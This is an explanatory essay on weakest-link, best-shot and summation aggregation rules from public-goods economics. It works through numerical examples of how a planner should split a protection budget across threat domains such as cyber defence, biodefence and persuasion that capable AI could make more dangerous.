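# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation rules for allocating protection across AI-enabled threats

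## Public goods and the ways in which separate protective efforts combine

An aggregation rule is a function that turns separate efforts into one overall level of a shared good such as safety. Three that economists use are weakest-link, best-shot and summation. Under the weakest-link rule, the overall level equals the smallest effort. Under the best-shot rule it equals the largest, and under summation it equals the total, so one effort can replace another.

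A government with a limited budget may want to protect against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and mass persuasion, all of which capable AI could make easier, and against AI systems that act outside human control. Each of these is a threat domain, meaning a class of danger with its own defences. Money spent on screening orders for synthetic DNA can't be spent on patching hospital software. How the government should split its budget depends partly on the rule by which protection in one domain combines with protection in the others. Economists developed a theory from the proverb about the chain and its weakest link, which might seem to supply that rule, but they were studying how neighbours or nations share the cost of something they all use.

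### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that typically nobody can withhold from those who did not pay (Whiteside, 2009, in a review of *Why Cooperate?*). The classic example is a lighthouse, whose beam reaches every ship. National defence is another, because an army can hardly protect one house from invasion without also protecting the house next door.

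Such goods are prone to free riding, in which people enjoy the benefit and leave the cost to others. Suppose a lighthouse costs $10,000 a year and ten shipowners would each gain $3,000 a year from it. Together they would gain $30,000, but no owner will pay for it alone, and each has a reason to hope that the others will pay. Four owners could cover the cost among themselves, but the other six would then benefit for free. If every owner waits for others to pay, the lighthouse goes unfunded.

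The amount of some public goods is roughly the sum of what people contribute, as economists long assumed was true of all public goods. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, uses greenhouse gases as the example. Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air does as much good in one country as in another, and one country's cuts will not suffice while the others go on polluting.

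### The island and the missile

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good available to everybody need not be the sum of individual contributions. He called the function that converts contributions into that amount a "social composition function", and described two cases in which it is not a sum.

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. If one of them stops at three metres while the others build to five, a sea that rises above three metres floods the whole island, and the extra two metres elsewhere are wasted. No islander gains anything by building higher than the lowest of his neighbours. Other writers have since added examples, such as a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship, or a pretty village spoiled by a single eyesore.

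Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, collects several of these examples and then identifies a flaw in the original. A nervous islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. Brooks works this out for a square island divided between two people into western and eastern halves, each with a coastline as long as two sides of the square. The nervous islander builds the equivalent of three sides, two along his coast and one down the middle. The neighbour can use the middle wall too, so he needs only two more sides to enclose his own half. Together they build five sides, whereas a common dyke around the coast would have taken four.

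The common dyke is therefore cheaper, and once the two have agreed on one, the weakest-link rule applies again, because raising one stretch of it helps nobody. Brooks takes this as a reason to doubt the standard theory of weakest-link goods. The rule holds on Anarchia because the islanders share one perimeter with no walls inside it, but people can sometimes add internal barriers. For example, a hospital that can split its computer network into sealed segments no longer depends entirely on the security of its worst-kept machine.

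Hirshleifer illustrated the best-shot rule with a Cold War example in which several anti-missile batteries fire at a nuclear missile heading for a city. One hit saves everybody, and further hits on the same missile add no protection. Asteroid defence, the main subject of the Econ Focus piece, works the same way. One successful interception protects the whole planet, and a rich country could in principle pay for it alone.

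The missile story is ambiguous. Only the best shot counts once the firing is over, but nobody knows beforehand which battery will hit, so a second battery with an independent chance of hitting improves the city's odds. The pure best-shot rule, in which every effort below the largest is redundant, fits a search for the best design better than it fits a series of independent tries.

Pure cases are rare. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, observed that most international problems have a milder form, which they call weaker-link or better-shot. In a weaker-link case, the smallest contribution matters most, the second smallest somewhat less, and so on up. Their examples include the eradication of crop pests and the precautions that users of a computer network take against viruses. In a better-shot case, the largest contribution matters most, the second largest somewhat less,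 and so on down. Polio had two vaccines, Jonas Salk's inactivated one and Albert Sabin's oral one, and whichever is ranked second still did a lot of good. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to a diagram in his original article, had already mentioned a family of rules between the minimum and the sum.

### Alliances, terrorism, disease and computers

The economist Todd Sandler and various co-authors did much to bring the idea into public policy. He calls the aggregation rule "aggregation technology". In *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, Sandler (2006) applied the idea to how allies share the burden of defence, to counterterrorism and to the spread of weapons, and argued that in each field a different rule can lead to a profoundly different policy.

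Troops from different allies roughly add up when they form a common reserve, but when each ally holds its own sector of a long front, the thinnest sector may determine whether the front holds. In counterterrorism, Arce and Sandler class proactive measures as better-shot, because if one country breaks up a terrorist group, every country that the group might have attacked is safer. Disease eradication is mostly a weakest-link problem, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Some countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox by themselves, so the worldwide campaign depended on help from others.

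Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian illustrates the rules with a walled city. Under summation, the city has one wall, whose strength depends on the total work of its builders. Under weakest link, the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

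### Contributors, domains and layers

In the original theory, the efforts being combined come from separate contributors, such as islanders, allied governments or programmers. Someone dividing one budget among several threats may instead be combining defences across threat domains, such as cyber and biology, or layers of defence against a single threat. A government might defend against an engineered virus by screening orders for synthetic DNA so that fewer people can make the virus, watching for early signs of an outbreak, and stockpiling protective equipment.

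Varian's city illustrates the difference between domains and layers. Domains are like stretches of the same wall, where an enemy who gets through any one of them is inside. Layers are like walls built one behind the other, and an enemy has to get through them all. A planner who mistakes domains for layers will think that strength in one makes up for a gap in another. A planner who makes the opposite mistake will try to perfect every layer when one sound layer would have been enough.

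Game theorists already use Hirshleifer's vocabulary in this wider way. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) opens with what it calls the classical weakest-link game. One defender and one attacker each spread a budget over a number of nodes, and the defender succeeds only if it allocates at least as much as the attacker to every node. Because there is only one defender, nobody can free ride. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) sets a weakest-link defender, who must hold everything, against a best-shot attacker, who needs one success. In both models the opponent can choose where to attack, whereas in Anarchia the sea rises everywhere and comes in at the low stretch.

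A programme can fall under several rules at once if its parts combine in different ways. When many laboratories look for a vaccine against a new virus, the search is close to best-shot, because the world ends up with roughly the best candidate that any of them finds. Distribution is weakest-link across countries if the aim is to stop the virus from circulating anywhere, because every country then has to vaccinate enough of its people, and the country with the lowest coverage can keep the virus circulating. Within one country, distribution is close to summation, since doses from different clinics more or less add up.

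How protective efforts combine depends as much on the aim as on the biology. If the goal is to save as many lives as possible, and eradication is out of reach, the lives each country saves add up, and poor coverage in one place takes away only part of the benefit elsewhere. However well the vaccine works, it does nothing against an attack on the power grid. It therefore makes sense to call a vaccine weakest-link or best-shot only after specifying which efforts are combining and for what purpose.

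### Where the money should go, and who will pay

This literature covers two questions, and answers to one are often mistaken for answers to the other. The planner's question is where a single decision-maker who controls the whole protective budget should spend it. The incentive question is whether each party will pay its share when every party decides for itself. Hirshleifer's 1983 article addressed the incentive question, since it was about voluntary contributions on Anarchia, an imaginary island where nobody is in charge.

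In Varian's analysis, the party that makes the effort may not be the one a planner would choose, even in the simple case where efforts add up. When two parties decide independently, the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost generally does all the work and the other free-rides. A planner would assign the work to the party with the lower cost, which may be the free rider.

The contrast is sharper under the weakest-link rule. This rule gives parties a comparatively strong incentive to contribute, because a party that shirks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed the prediction that free riding is least under weakest-link and greatest under best-shot. But the rule also makes a planner's task harder, because every party must raise its effort before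 the whole gets any safer. Varian finds that the optimal level of reliability is therefore lower under weakest-link than under summation. A claim that weakest-link goods "do well" may thus be about the incentive to contribute or about the level of reliability a planner would choose.

### Should protection be equal everywhere?

Common advice about catastrophic risk assumes that protection is only as strong as its weakest link and bases the budget on that. A breach here means a failure of protection in one domain that is large enough to cause the catastrophe by itself. If a breach in any domain is enough, the domains seem to resemble the stretches of Anarchia's dyke, where any height above the lowest stretch is wasted. The planner should then apparently strengthen the least protected domain until all are equally protected.

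That advice works on Anarchia because height is a common measure for every stretch of dyke and the island faces only one sea. Cyber defence and vaccine stockpiles have no such common measure, so "equal" protection might mean equal spending or equal residual risk, the probability of a breach that remains in a domain after the money is spent. The two can differ greatly if one domain is much cheaper to protect than another. On Anarchia, any water high enough to top a five-metre stretch of dyke has already come in over a three-metre one, so the extra two metres are worthless. But an engineered virus and an attack on a power grid are separate threats, and a strong defence against the virus may stop it in a year when nobody attacks the grid. This leaves open whether protection should be equal everywhere when one breach in any domain is enough for catastrophe.

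## Minimum, maximum, sum and the cases between them

Suppose a planner can score protection in every domain on a single scale, in the way that height measures every stretch of a dyke. This is a big assumption to make about cyber defence and vaccine stockpiles, but with it one can work out exactly how each aggregation rule would divide a budget. The planner has a budget B and spends x₁ on domain 1, x₂ on domain 2 and so on, until the money runs out. Each unit of money buys aᵢ points of protection in domain i, so the level there is yᵢ = aᵢxᵢ. The three rules turn these levels into one overall level G:

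- weakest-link, or minimum: G = min(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)
- summation: G = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ
- best-shot, or maximum: G = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

Hirshleifer expected the minimum to apply where each party can in effect veto the total, and the maximum where anybody's effort might win one overwhelming prize. The planner chooses the spending that makes G as large as possible.

### One budget under three rules

Take a budget of 70 million dollars and three domains. One million buys 4 points of cyber defence, 2 points of biodefence or 1 point of defence against mass persuasion. (The numbers are invented.)

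Under the minimum, the best division of the budget makes the levels equal. If they were unequal, the planner could raise G by moving a little money from a domain above the lowest level to whatever is lowest. A level of L costs L/aᵢ in domain i, so one point in all three domains costs 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 million. The budget therefore buys 70/1.75 = 40 points in each domain, with 10 million going to cyber defence, 20 million to biodefence and 40 million to defence against persuasion.

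The domain where each million buys the least protection gets the most money. If the planner split the money equally, each domain would get about 23.3 million, and the levels would be roughly 93, 47 and 23. The overall level would be 23, little more than half of what the same budget could have achieved.

Because the planner pays for every domain at once, a cheaper method helps most where protection is most expensive. Suppose a discovery doubles the protection against persuasion that a given sum buys. The price of raising every domain by one point falls from 1.75 million to 1.25 million, and the overall level rises from 40 to 56. The same doubling in cyber defence would raise the overall level only to 43. After the persuasion discovery, spending on persuasion would fall from 40 million to 28 million, as the planner moved the savings to the other two domains.

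The planner equalises the final level of protection, including any that already exists. If cyber defence already stands at 60 points and the other two domains at zero, the planner spends the whole 70 million on those two, even though cyber defence is the cheapest to improve. This raises the two domains to about 47 points each.

Under summation, the planner puts all 70 million into cyber defence. Each million moved there from persuasion loses 1 point and gains 4, and with constant returns this stays true however much cyber defence already has. The total is 280 points, compared with 120 for the levelled division of 10, 20 and 40 million. But if the rule is really the minimum, putting everything into cyber defence gives an overall level of zero.

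The maximum is an odd rule for three unrelated threats, but it could describe three laboratories looking for the same vaccine, which gain 4, 2 and 1 points per million spent. Only the best result counts, so funding any other laboratory adds nothing. The most productive laboratory gets all 70 million and scores 280 points.

Summation and the maximum give the same result here because the best division under summation has only one level above zero, and the sum of a single number is also its maximum. The rules can still differ for other divisions. If two laboratories each produced 4 points per million, a planner who gave each 35 million would still get 280 under summation, but only 140 under the maximum.

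### When each extra million buys less

Constant returns are unrealistic for most defences. A security team will usually fix the worst vulnerabilities first, so later spending fixes less serious ones. Suppose instead that the level of protection in each domain is aᵢ√xᵢ, so the planner must quadruple spending to double the level.

Under summation, the planner now equalises marginal returns by moving money until the last million adds the same amount in every domain that gets any. The marginal return here is aᵢ/(2√xᵢ), which is equal across domains when spending is proportional to aᵢ squared, or 16 to 4 to 1. Cyber defence gets 53.3 million, biodefence 13.3 million and persuasion 3.3 million. The total is 38.3 points, compared with 33.5 if all the money had gone to cyber defence.

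Under the maximum, the whole budget still goes to one effort, since a second-best result adds nothing, however little it cost. But the choice of effort may now depend on the size of the budget. A rival laboratory that starts slowly but gains a constant half a point per million would score 15 points to the leading laboratory's 22 at 30 million, but 35 to its 33.5 at 70 million.

The minimum still requires equal levels, and these now cost more in the dear domains than before.

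| Rule | Spending with constant returns | Overall level | Spending with square-root returns | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 / 20 / 40 | 40 | 3.3 / 13.3 / 53.3 | 7.3 |
| Summation | 70 / 0 / 0 | 280 | 53.3 / 13.3 / 3.3 | 38.3 |
| Maximum | 70 / 0 / 0 | 280 | 70 / 0 / 0 | 33.5 |

*Spending in millions on cyber defence, biodefence and defence against persuasion, in that order.*

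With square-root returns, the minimum and summation rules both spread the money over all three domains, but the domain that gets the most under one rule gets the least under the other. (The amounts are exact mirror images only because each aᵢ is half the one before.) A sensible budget that covers every domain is therefore no evidence for the weakest-link rule, since diminishing returns are enough to explain it. The sign of the weakest-link rule is a budget that gives extra money to a domain because protection there is expensive.

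### A family that contains all three

Economists have a standard formula for cases in which one input can partly replace another, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use it as an aggregation rule:

G = (β₁y₁ʳ + β₂y₂ʳ + … + βₙyₙʳ)^(1/r)

The β's are positive weights for each domain's importance. The exponent r, which can be any number except zero, controls how much a high level in one domain makes up for a low level in another.

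For example, if two domains have levels of 10 and 40 and weights of one half each, the formula gives their ordinary average, 25, at r = 1. This average ranks every division of a budget exactly as the sum does. As r falls, the result moves towards the lower level. It is about 20 when r is close to zero, 16 at r = −1, and approaches 10, the minimum, as r goes to minus infinity. As r rises above 1, the result moves towards the higher level. It is about 29 at r = 2 and approaches 40, the maximum, as r goes to infinity.

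A rule is weaker-link if r is below 1 and better-shot if r is above 1. This fits Arce and Sandler's test for two contributors, under which a rule is weaker-link if adding a given amount to the smaller contribution helps more than adding it to the larger one, and better-shot if adding it to the larger one helps at least as much.

Arce and Sandler illustrate the weaker-link and better-shot cases with tables of benefits. In one of their weaker-link tables, one unit of effort from one party gives a benefit of 2. A second unit raises this to 3 if the same party supplies it and to 4 if the other party does. In their better-shot table, the first unit gives 4, and a second raises this to 7 from the same party but only to 6 from the other. A planner with two units to allocate would therefore split them between the parties in the weaker-link case and give both to one party in the better-shot case.

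Economists usually describe a CES function by its elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). This is the percentage by which the planner changes the ratio of two levels when their relative cost changes by one per cent. An elasticity of zero gives the minimum rule, because the planner keeps the levels equal whatever they cost. Summation is the limit as s goes to infinity, where the planner spends all the money on the cheaper level even if the difference in cost is tiny.

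When the elasticity s is 1 or less, zero protection in any domain makes the overall level zero, however high the others are. When s is greater than 1, a planner can leave a domain undefended and still have some protection overall. Arce and Sandler's weaker-link tables fit the second case, because one party's effort does some good even if the other does nothing.

The term "weak link" has a narrower meaning in the economics of growth. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses it for tasks whose elasticity of substitution is below 1, so that every task is essential. In its simplest example, which has no weights, infinite output of every task but one leaves total output equal to the output of the remaining task. If the other outputs are finite, the total is lower. With levels of 10 and 40 and r = −1, the formula without weights gives 8, which is less than either level.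 Leaving out equal weights rescales the total but does not change how the planner should divide the money.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damage to one link can cause great harm. The examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory by someone misusing an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering. The argument covers how much harm follows when one link breaks, but not how protection of the financial system combines with protection of the laboratory.

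### How spending follows cost

The CES formula gives a simple rule for dividing the budget on the weaker-link side. Suppose returns are constant and weights are equal, and let cᵢ = 1/aᵢ be the cost of one point of protection in domain i.

At the best division, the last dollar must add the same amount to G in every domain, or the planner would move it. One more point in domain i raises G in proportion to yᵢ^(r − 1) and costs cᵢ, so the ratio of yᵢ^(r − 1) to cᵢ must be the same everywhere. Since r − 1 equals −1/s, the level yᵢ is proportional to cᵢ^(−s). Spending on domain i is cᵢyᵢ, so it is proportional to cᵢ^(1 − s).

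Take two domains in which a point of protection costs 1 and 4:

| Elasticity s | Share of money to the cheap domain | Share to the dear domain | Level in the cheap domain relative to the dear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 16 |

The elasticity s determines whether a domain where protection is expensive should get more money or less. If s is below 1, the expensive domain should get more than a cheaper one, though not enough to reach the same level of protection unless s is zero. If s is above 1, it should get less. If s is exactly 1, an equal split of money is best whatever protection costs. In the three-domain example, the equal split that did so badly under the minimum is therefore the best division at s = 1. At s = 2 the best division is 40, 20 and 10 million, the reverse of the best one under the minimum.

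Unequal weights multiply each domain's share by βᵢ to the power s before the shares are scaled to add up to the budget. The weights matter less as the elasticity s falls, and under the minimum they have no effect. If the minimum rule really applies, a domain's lower importance doesn't justify giving it less protection.

The elasticity also determines how much the choice of scale affects spending. Suppose someone rescores biodefence so that each old point becomes two new ones, which halves the cost of a point. At s = 1, spending on biodefence stays the same, but at any other elasticity it shifts if the weights are unchanged. Under the minimum, biodefence would get less money even though only the units had changed. The advice to equalise levels therefore depends on the assumption that 40 points of cyber defence and 40 points of biodefence are equally protective.

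Diminishing returns can produce the same allocation as a weaker-link rule. In the working paper that preceded their article, also called *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, Cornes and Hartley (2006) let each effort have its own exponent, and their general formula includes a plain sum of efforts with diminishing returns. For example, a planner would also choose the summation budget of 53.3, 13.3 and 3.3 million under a CES rule with constant returns in money, an elasticity of 2 and weights of 4, 2 and 1. An observer who saw only the spending could not tell which problem the planner was solving, but the distinction does not affect how to divide a fixed budget.

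CES is one of several competing functional forms that connect the minimum to the sum, as Arce and Sandler note. Hirshleifer ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each rank its own weight. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have zero.

In between, this rule can produce very different budgets from CES. Suppose the two domains again have costs of 1 and 4, with a budget of 100, a weight of 1 on the lower level and a weight of w on the higher one. Levelling both domains at 20 gives an overall level of 20 + 20w, while putting everything into the cheaper domain gives 100w. The overall level changes linearly between those two divisions, so one of them is always best, and the best choice switches at w = 0.25. A planner should split the budget 20/80 if w is 0.2 and 100/0 if w is 0.3. Under CES,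 the split would instead move gradually through 33/67 and 50/50 as the elasticity rose. Calling a set of threats "weaker-link" therefore doesn't determine how much each should get.

### Why the formula fails for better-shot rules

When r is greater than 1, the elasticity s = 1/(1 − r) is negative, and the spending formula gives an answer that looks plausible but is wrong. At r = 2, for instance, s is −1, and spending proportional to cᵢ² gives about 6% to the domain with a cost of 1 and 94% to the domain with a cost of 4. With a budget of 100 and no weights, the levels are about 5.9 and 23.5, and G is about 24. Spending the whole budget on the cheaper domain would give a G of 100, and spending it all on the more expensive one would give 25.

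Under a better-shot rule, the formula gives the worst division of the budget. It is derived by setting marginal returns equal, which finds the best division only if returns fall as a level rises, and here they rise. Moving a dollar in either direction from that point raises the marginal return in the domain that receives it and lowers it in the other, so the planner does best to keep moving money until one domain has the whole budget. Economists call this a corner solution. With constant returns in each effort and equal weights, the planner gives the whole budget to the cheapest effort at every value of r from 1 upwards, so summation, every better-shot rule and the pure maximum all produce the same allocation.

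Two things can lead a planner to spread contributions across efforts instead of choosing the corner. The first is a limit on how much any single effort can absorb. In Arce and Sandler's better-shot table, neither party can contribute more than two units, so after the first two have gone to one party, a third must go to the other, raising the benefit from 7 to 9. The second is diminishing returns strong enough to outweigh the better-shot effect. With square-root returns, yᵢʳ grows in proportion to spending raised to the power r/2, so the planner spreads the money whenever r is below 2. A funder could therefore have good reason to back several vaccine laboratories even though the best result counts most. Under the pure maximum, with results known in advance, diminishing returns never justify spreading the money, however strong they are.

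### Thresholds

The minimum is easy to confuse with a threshold good, which has no value until provision reaches a certain point, like a bridge that is useless until it reaches the far bank. An aggregation rule determines how separate efforts produce the overall level of protection, and a threshold affects how the benefit depends on that level, so a threshold can accompany any of the three rules. Under the minimum without a threshold, raising the lowest level from 10 to 11 makes everybody a little safer. If protection is worth nothing until every domain has 50 points, the planner in the three-domain example, with constant returns, needs 87.5 million. Spending 70 million would buy 40 points in each domain and provide no benefit. Under summation with a threshold of 200 points, spending 50 million on cyber defence is enough, which leaves 20 million of the 70 million for other uses.

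## Independent threats: why protection can add up even when any breach is catastrophic

The argument for levelling protection across domains has three steps:

1. A breach in any one domain is enough to cause the catastrophe.
2. Overall protection is therefore only as good as protection in the least protected domain.
3. So the planner should strengthen the least protected domain until all domains are equally protected.

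Step 3 follows from step 2, but step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Suppose an engineered virus and an attack on the power grid each have an independent 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 19%. A vaccine that removed all risk from the virus would cut that chance to 10%. Yet step 2 implies that the vaccine would achieve nothing, because the grid would be as weak as before.

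The argument depends on confusing outcomes with probabilities. Once the threats have struck, society is safe only if its worst-performing defence held. Beforehand, the planner knows only how likely each defence is to hold, and the chance that all of them hold depends on whether they tend to fail together. On Hirshleifer's island they do, because the same sea threatens every stretch of the dyke. Step 2 follows from step 1 only with a further premise that links the domains in a similar way, such as an attacker who can pick the least protected one.

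### The any-breach formula

In an any-breach structure, which engineers call a series system, a catastrophe happens if there is a breach in at least one domain. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the residual risks. If the threats are independent, meaning that a breach in one domain would tell the planner nothing about the chance of a breach in another, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the separate survival chances. The chance of catastrophe is therefore

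P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For two independent threats, the probability of at least one breach is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term corrects for double-counting cases in which both breaches occur. It lowers the total by one percentage point when both risks are 10%, and by much less when they are smaller. For example, risks of 2% and 3% add up to 5%, while the exact probability is 4.94%.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

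ln(1 − P) = ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + … + ln(1 − pₙ)

If the planner scores each domain by the logarithm of its survival chance, independent threats in an any-breach structure follow the summation rule exactly, for risks of any size below 100%. For a small risk p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the total risk is close to the sum of the separate risks, provided that sum is also small. Twenty independent risks of 5% add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one breach is 64%.

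When the risks are small, the planner should therefore equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar spent in each funded domain removes the same amount of risk. The remaining risks need not be equal.

### Two threats and a budget of four

Suppose two independent threats each start at a 10% risk. Spending x on the first cuts its risk to 0.1e^(−x), and spending x on the second cuts its risk to 0.1e^(−0.25x), so one unit of money removes 63% of the first risk but 22% of the second. The planner has four units to spend.

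At any level of spending, extra money lowers the first risk at a rate equal to that risk, and the second at a rate equal to a quarter of the second risk. The two rates match when the second risk is four times the first. With this budget, that happens when the planner spends about 1.9 on the first threat and 2.1 on the second.

| Spending on first / second threat | First risk | Second risk | Sum | Exact chance of catastrophe |
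|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 / 0 | 0.2% | 10% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 1.9 / 2.1 (best) | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 0.8 / 3.2 (equal risks) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 8.8% |

Dividing the budget so that the two risks are equal leaves about a fifth more total risk than the best split. A planner who insisted on equal risks would need a budget of nearly five units to reduce the total to 7.4%. Starting from the equal-risk split, moving a tenth of a unit to the first threat lowers its risk by 0.43 percentage points and raises the other threat's risk by only 0.11. Minimising the exact chance of at least one breach, instead of the sum of the two risks, would change the best split by less than 0.05 units.

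The best split changes with the budget. The first 1.4 units should all go to the first threat, where money reduces risk more. After that, 20% of each further unit should go to the first threat and 80% to the second. A planner with a small budget should therefore leave the second threat's risk at 10%, while one with a large budget should spend most of it on that threat. With square-root returns, a budget favouring the more expensive domain was a reliable sign of the weakest-link rule, but it isn't when risks fall exponentially, because a planner who adds up the risks can then favour that domain too.

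Levelling can be right for independent threats, but for a different reason. If a unit of money removed the same fraction of either risk, the marginal condition would require equal risks. The case for levelling would then depend on how money reduces each risk, which isn't part of step 1 of the argument.

Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *A Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, used the same kind of curve to criticise how the United States Congress divided counterterrorism money after 2001. In one of their examples, the government has $1 billion to protect a chemical plant with a 2% risk of a successful attack and the Golden Gate Bridge with a 5% risk. A successful attack on either would cause the same loss. The efficient division gives $340 million to the plant and $660 million to the bridge, which lowers the risks to 1.01% and 0.69%. The plant ends up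 with the higher risk because it is harder to protect. Until the last part of the paper, the model assumes that guarding one target doesn't send attackers to another.

Levelling would have done only slightly worse in that example. With the same curves, it would leave each target at about 0.87%, for a total of 1.74% instead of 1.70%. The difference is small because money is only one and a half times as effective at the bridge as at the plant, compared with four times in the example above. How much worse levelling does depends mainly on how much the effectiveness of money differs between domains.

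The philosopher Toby Ord proposes another simple rule in *The Precipice*, which he calls the "Principle of Proportionality". Under this rule, when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should fund work on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* traces the principle to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which states it as a conjecture. The critique adds that tractability probably differs, since scientists understand biological risks much better than the risk from unaligned AI.

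Whether proportional funding is best also depends on how risk falls with spending. It is best if each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of that risk's original size. It is not best if risk falls exponentially with spending, even when money is equally effective against every risk. Suppose two risks start at 10% and 1%, and each unit of money spent on either removes 63% of whatever remains of it. A planner with four units should spend about 3.15 on the larger risk and 0.85 on the smaller. That ratio is less than four to one, while proportional funding would require ten to one.

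### Why a weak domain still deserves some priority

The any-breach formula gives a reason to favour weak domains even when nobody is choosing where to attack. Making a breach by the virus less likely helps only if the grid holds, because otherwise the catastrophe happens anyway. Cutting risk by one percentage point therefore helps most in the domain where a breach is most likely, because the remaining domains then have the best chance of all holding.

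Engineers measure this effect with Birnbaum importance, which Zygmunt Wilhelm Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, define it as the rate at which the system's reliability rises with one component's reliability while the others stay fixed. For two independent components in series, the system's reliability is the product of theirs, so each component's importance equals the other's reliability. A component's importance is also the probability that it is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it fails.

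The size of the effect depends on the size of the risks. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studied the same problem for threats to human survival, and Elga worked out some simple cases in an online discussion of the paper. With risks of 10% and 1%, removing a small amount of risk from the weaker domain does 10% more good than removing the same amount from the stronger one (0.99/0.90). With risks of 20% and 1%, it does about 24% more good, and with risks of 90% and 1%, it does 9.9 times as much good. A commenter had pointed out that real extinction risks are probably low enough for simple addition to work, and Elga agreed that the difference is modest for risks below 10%.

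Rausand concludes that to improve a series system one should improve its weakest component, which is good advice if every component costs the same to improve. When costs differ, the planner can use Rausand's method for other parameters, which multiplies a component's importance by the parameter's effect on its reliability. With money as the parameter, the planner should compare domains by importance times the risk that a dollar removes. In the two-threat example, the weaker domain's importance premium hardly affects the best split. At that split the premium is about 5%, while a little extra money removes four times as large a fraction of the risk in the stronger domain as in the weaker one.

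Elga and colleagues give a formula that shows both regimes. They assume that the chance of surviving each risk rises linearly with the money spent on it, and they call the amount that the whole budget could add to that chance the risk's addressability. The best division depends on the ratio of each risk's survival chance to its addressability. The planner first funds the risk with the lowest ratio, which raises that ratio. Once it equals the next lowest, the planner funds both risks.

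Suppose the chance of surviving one catastrophe is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, and the whole budget could raise either the first to 9% or the second to 80%. The five-point gain is better than the forty-point gain, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%). Under the formula, the best split is 60% of the money on the first risk and 40% on the second, which raises the chance to 3.9%. Now suppose both survival chances start at 90%, and the whole budget could add five points to the first or four to the second. Under the same formula, all the money goes to the first. When survival is already likely, the planner can almost ignore the starting levels and fund whichever protection reduces risk by the most points per dollar.

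### What people do with such problems

Intuition is a poor guide to dividing money among risks. Elga and colleagues asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent existential risks to minimise the chance that any disaster happened. Participants took addressability into account, but they spread the money more evenly than the formula recommends and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better in a second experiment that showed them how much full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each risk.

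Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found an error in the other direction. In nine experiments, 3,653 people considered ventures that needed two independent things to go right, and they overvalued improvements to the less likely one. If the two chances are 20% and 40%, raising the 20% to 35% is worth exactly as much as raising the 40% to 70%, because either change lifts the overall chance from 8% to 14%. In the first experiment, participants could earn such improvements by typing letters on a keyboard. They agreed to type 59% of the time to improve the weaker requirement and 49% of the time for an equally valuable improvement to the stronger one. The preference persisted when improving the stronger requirement was the better deal, and when the experimenters displayed the overall chance of success.

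The tasks may explain the difference. Lewis and colleagues offered single improvements, mostly of equal value, whereas Elga's participants had to divide a budget among three risks that varied in two respects. Inattention may also contribute, since the less attentive participants in the worst-first experiments tended to favour the improvement that was larger in percentage points, which was usually to the stronger requirement. Whatever the explanation, levelling can feel right even to people who have the correct figures.

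Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk. They observe that people are fairly good at choosing groceries by price per ounce but bad at choosing among existential risks by risk reduction per dollar. But their tasks included very low chances of survival, where choosing by risk reduction per dollar fails. With risks of a few per cent, this method is nearly correct, provided the planner keeps recalculating the risk reduction per dollar as returns diminish.

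### Two other ways in which protection adds up

Protection also adds up when separate efforts go into one pool, such as troops that allies contribute to a common reserve. The efforts have to be interchangeable, and the pool has to be available to whoever needs it. Stockpiles of respirators don't meet the second condition if each region can use only its own.

The other case is harm that accumulates. Suppose a cyberattack would cost $10 billion and an outbreak another $10 billion, whether or not the other happened. The expected loss is then the sum of each event's probability times its loss. This sum is exact however large the risks are, even if the threats are not independent. It doesn't double count, because society loses $20 billion if both disasters happen. In an any-breach structure, by contrast, the first breach causes the whole catastrophe and a second adds no further loss.

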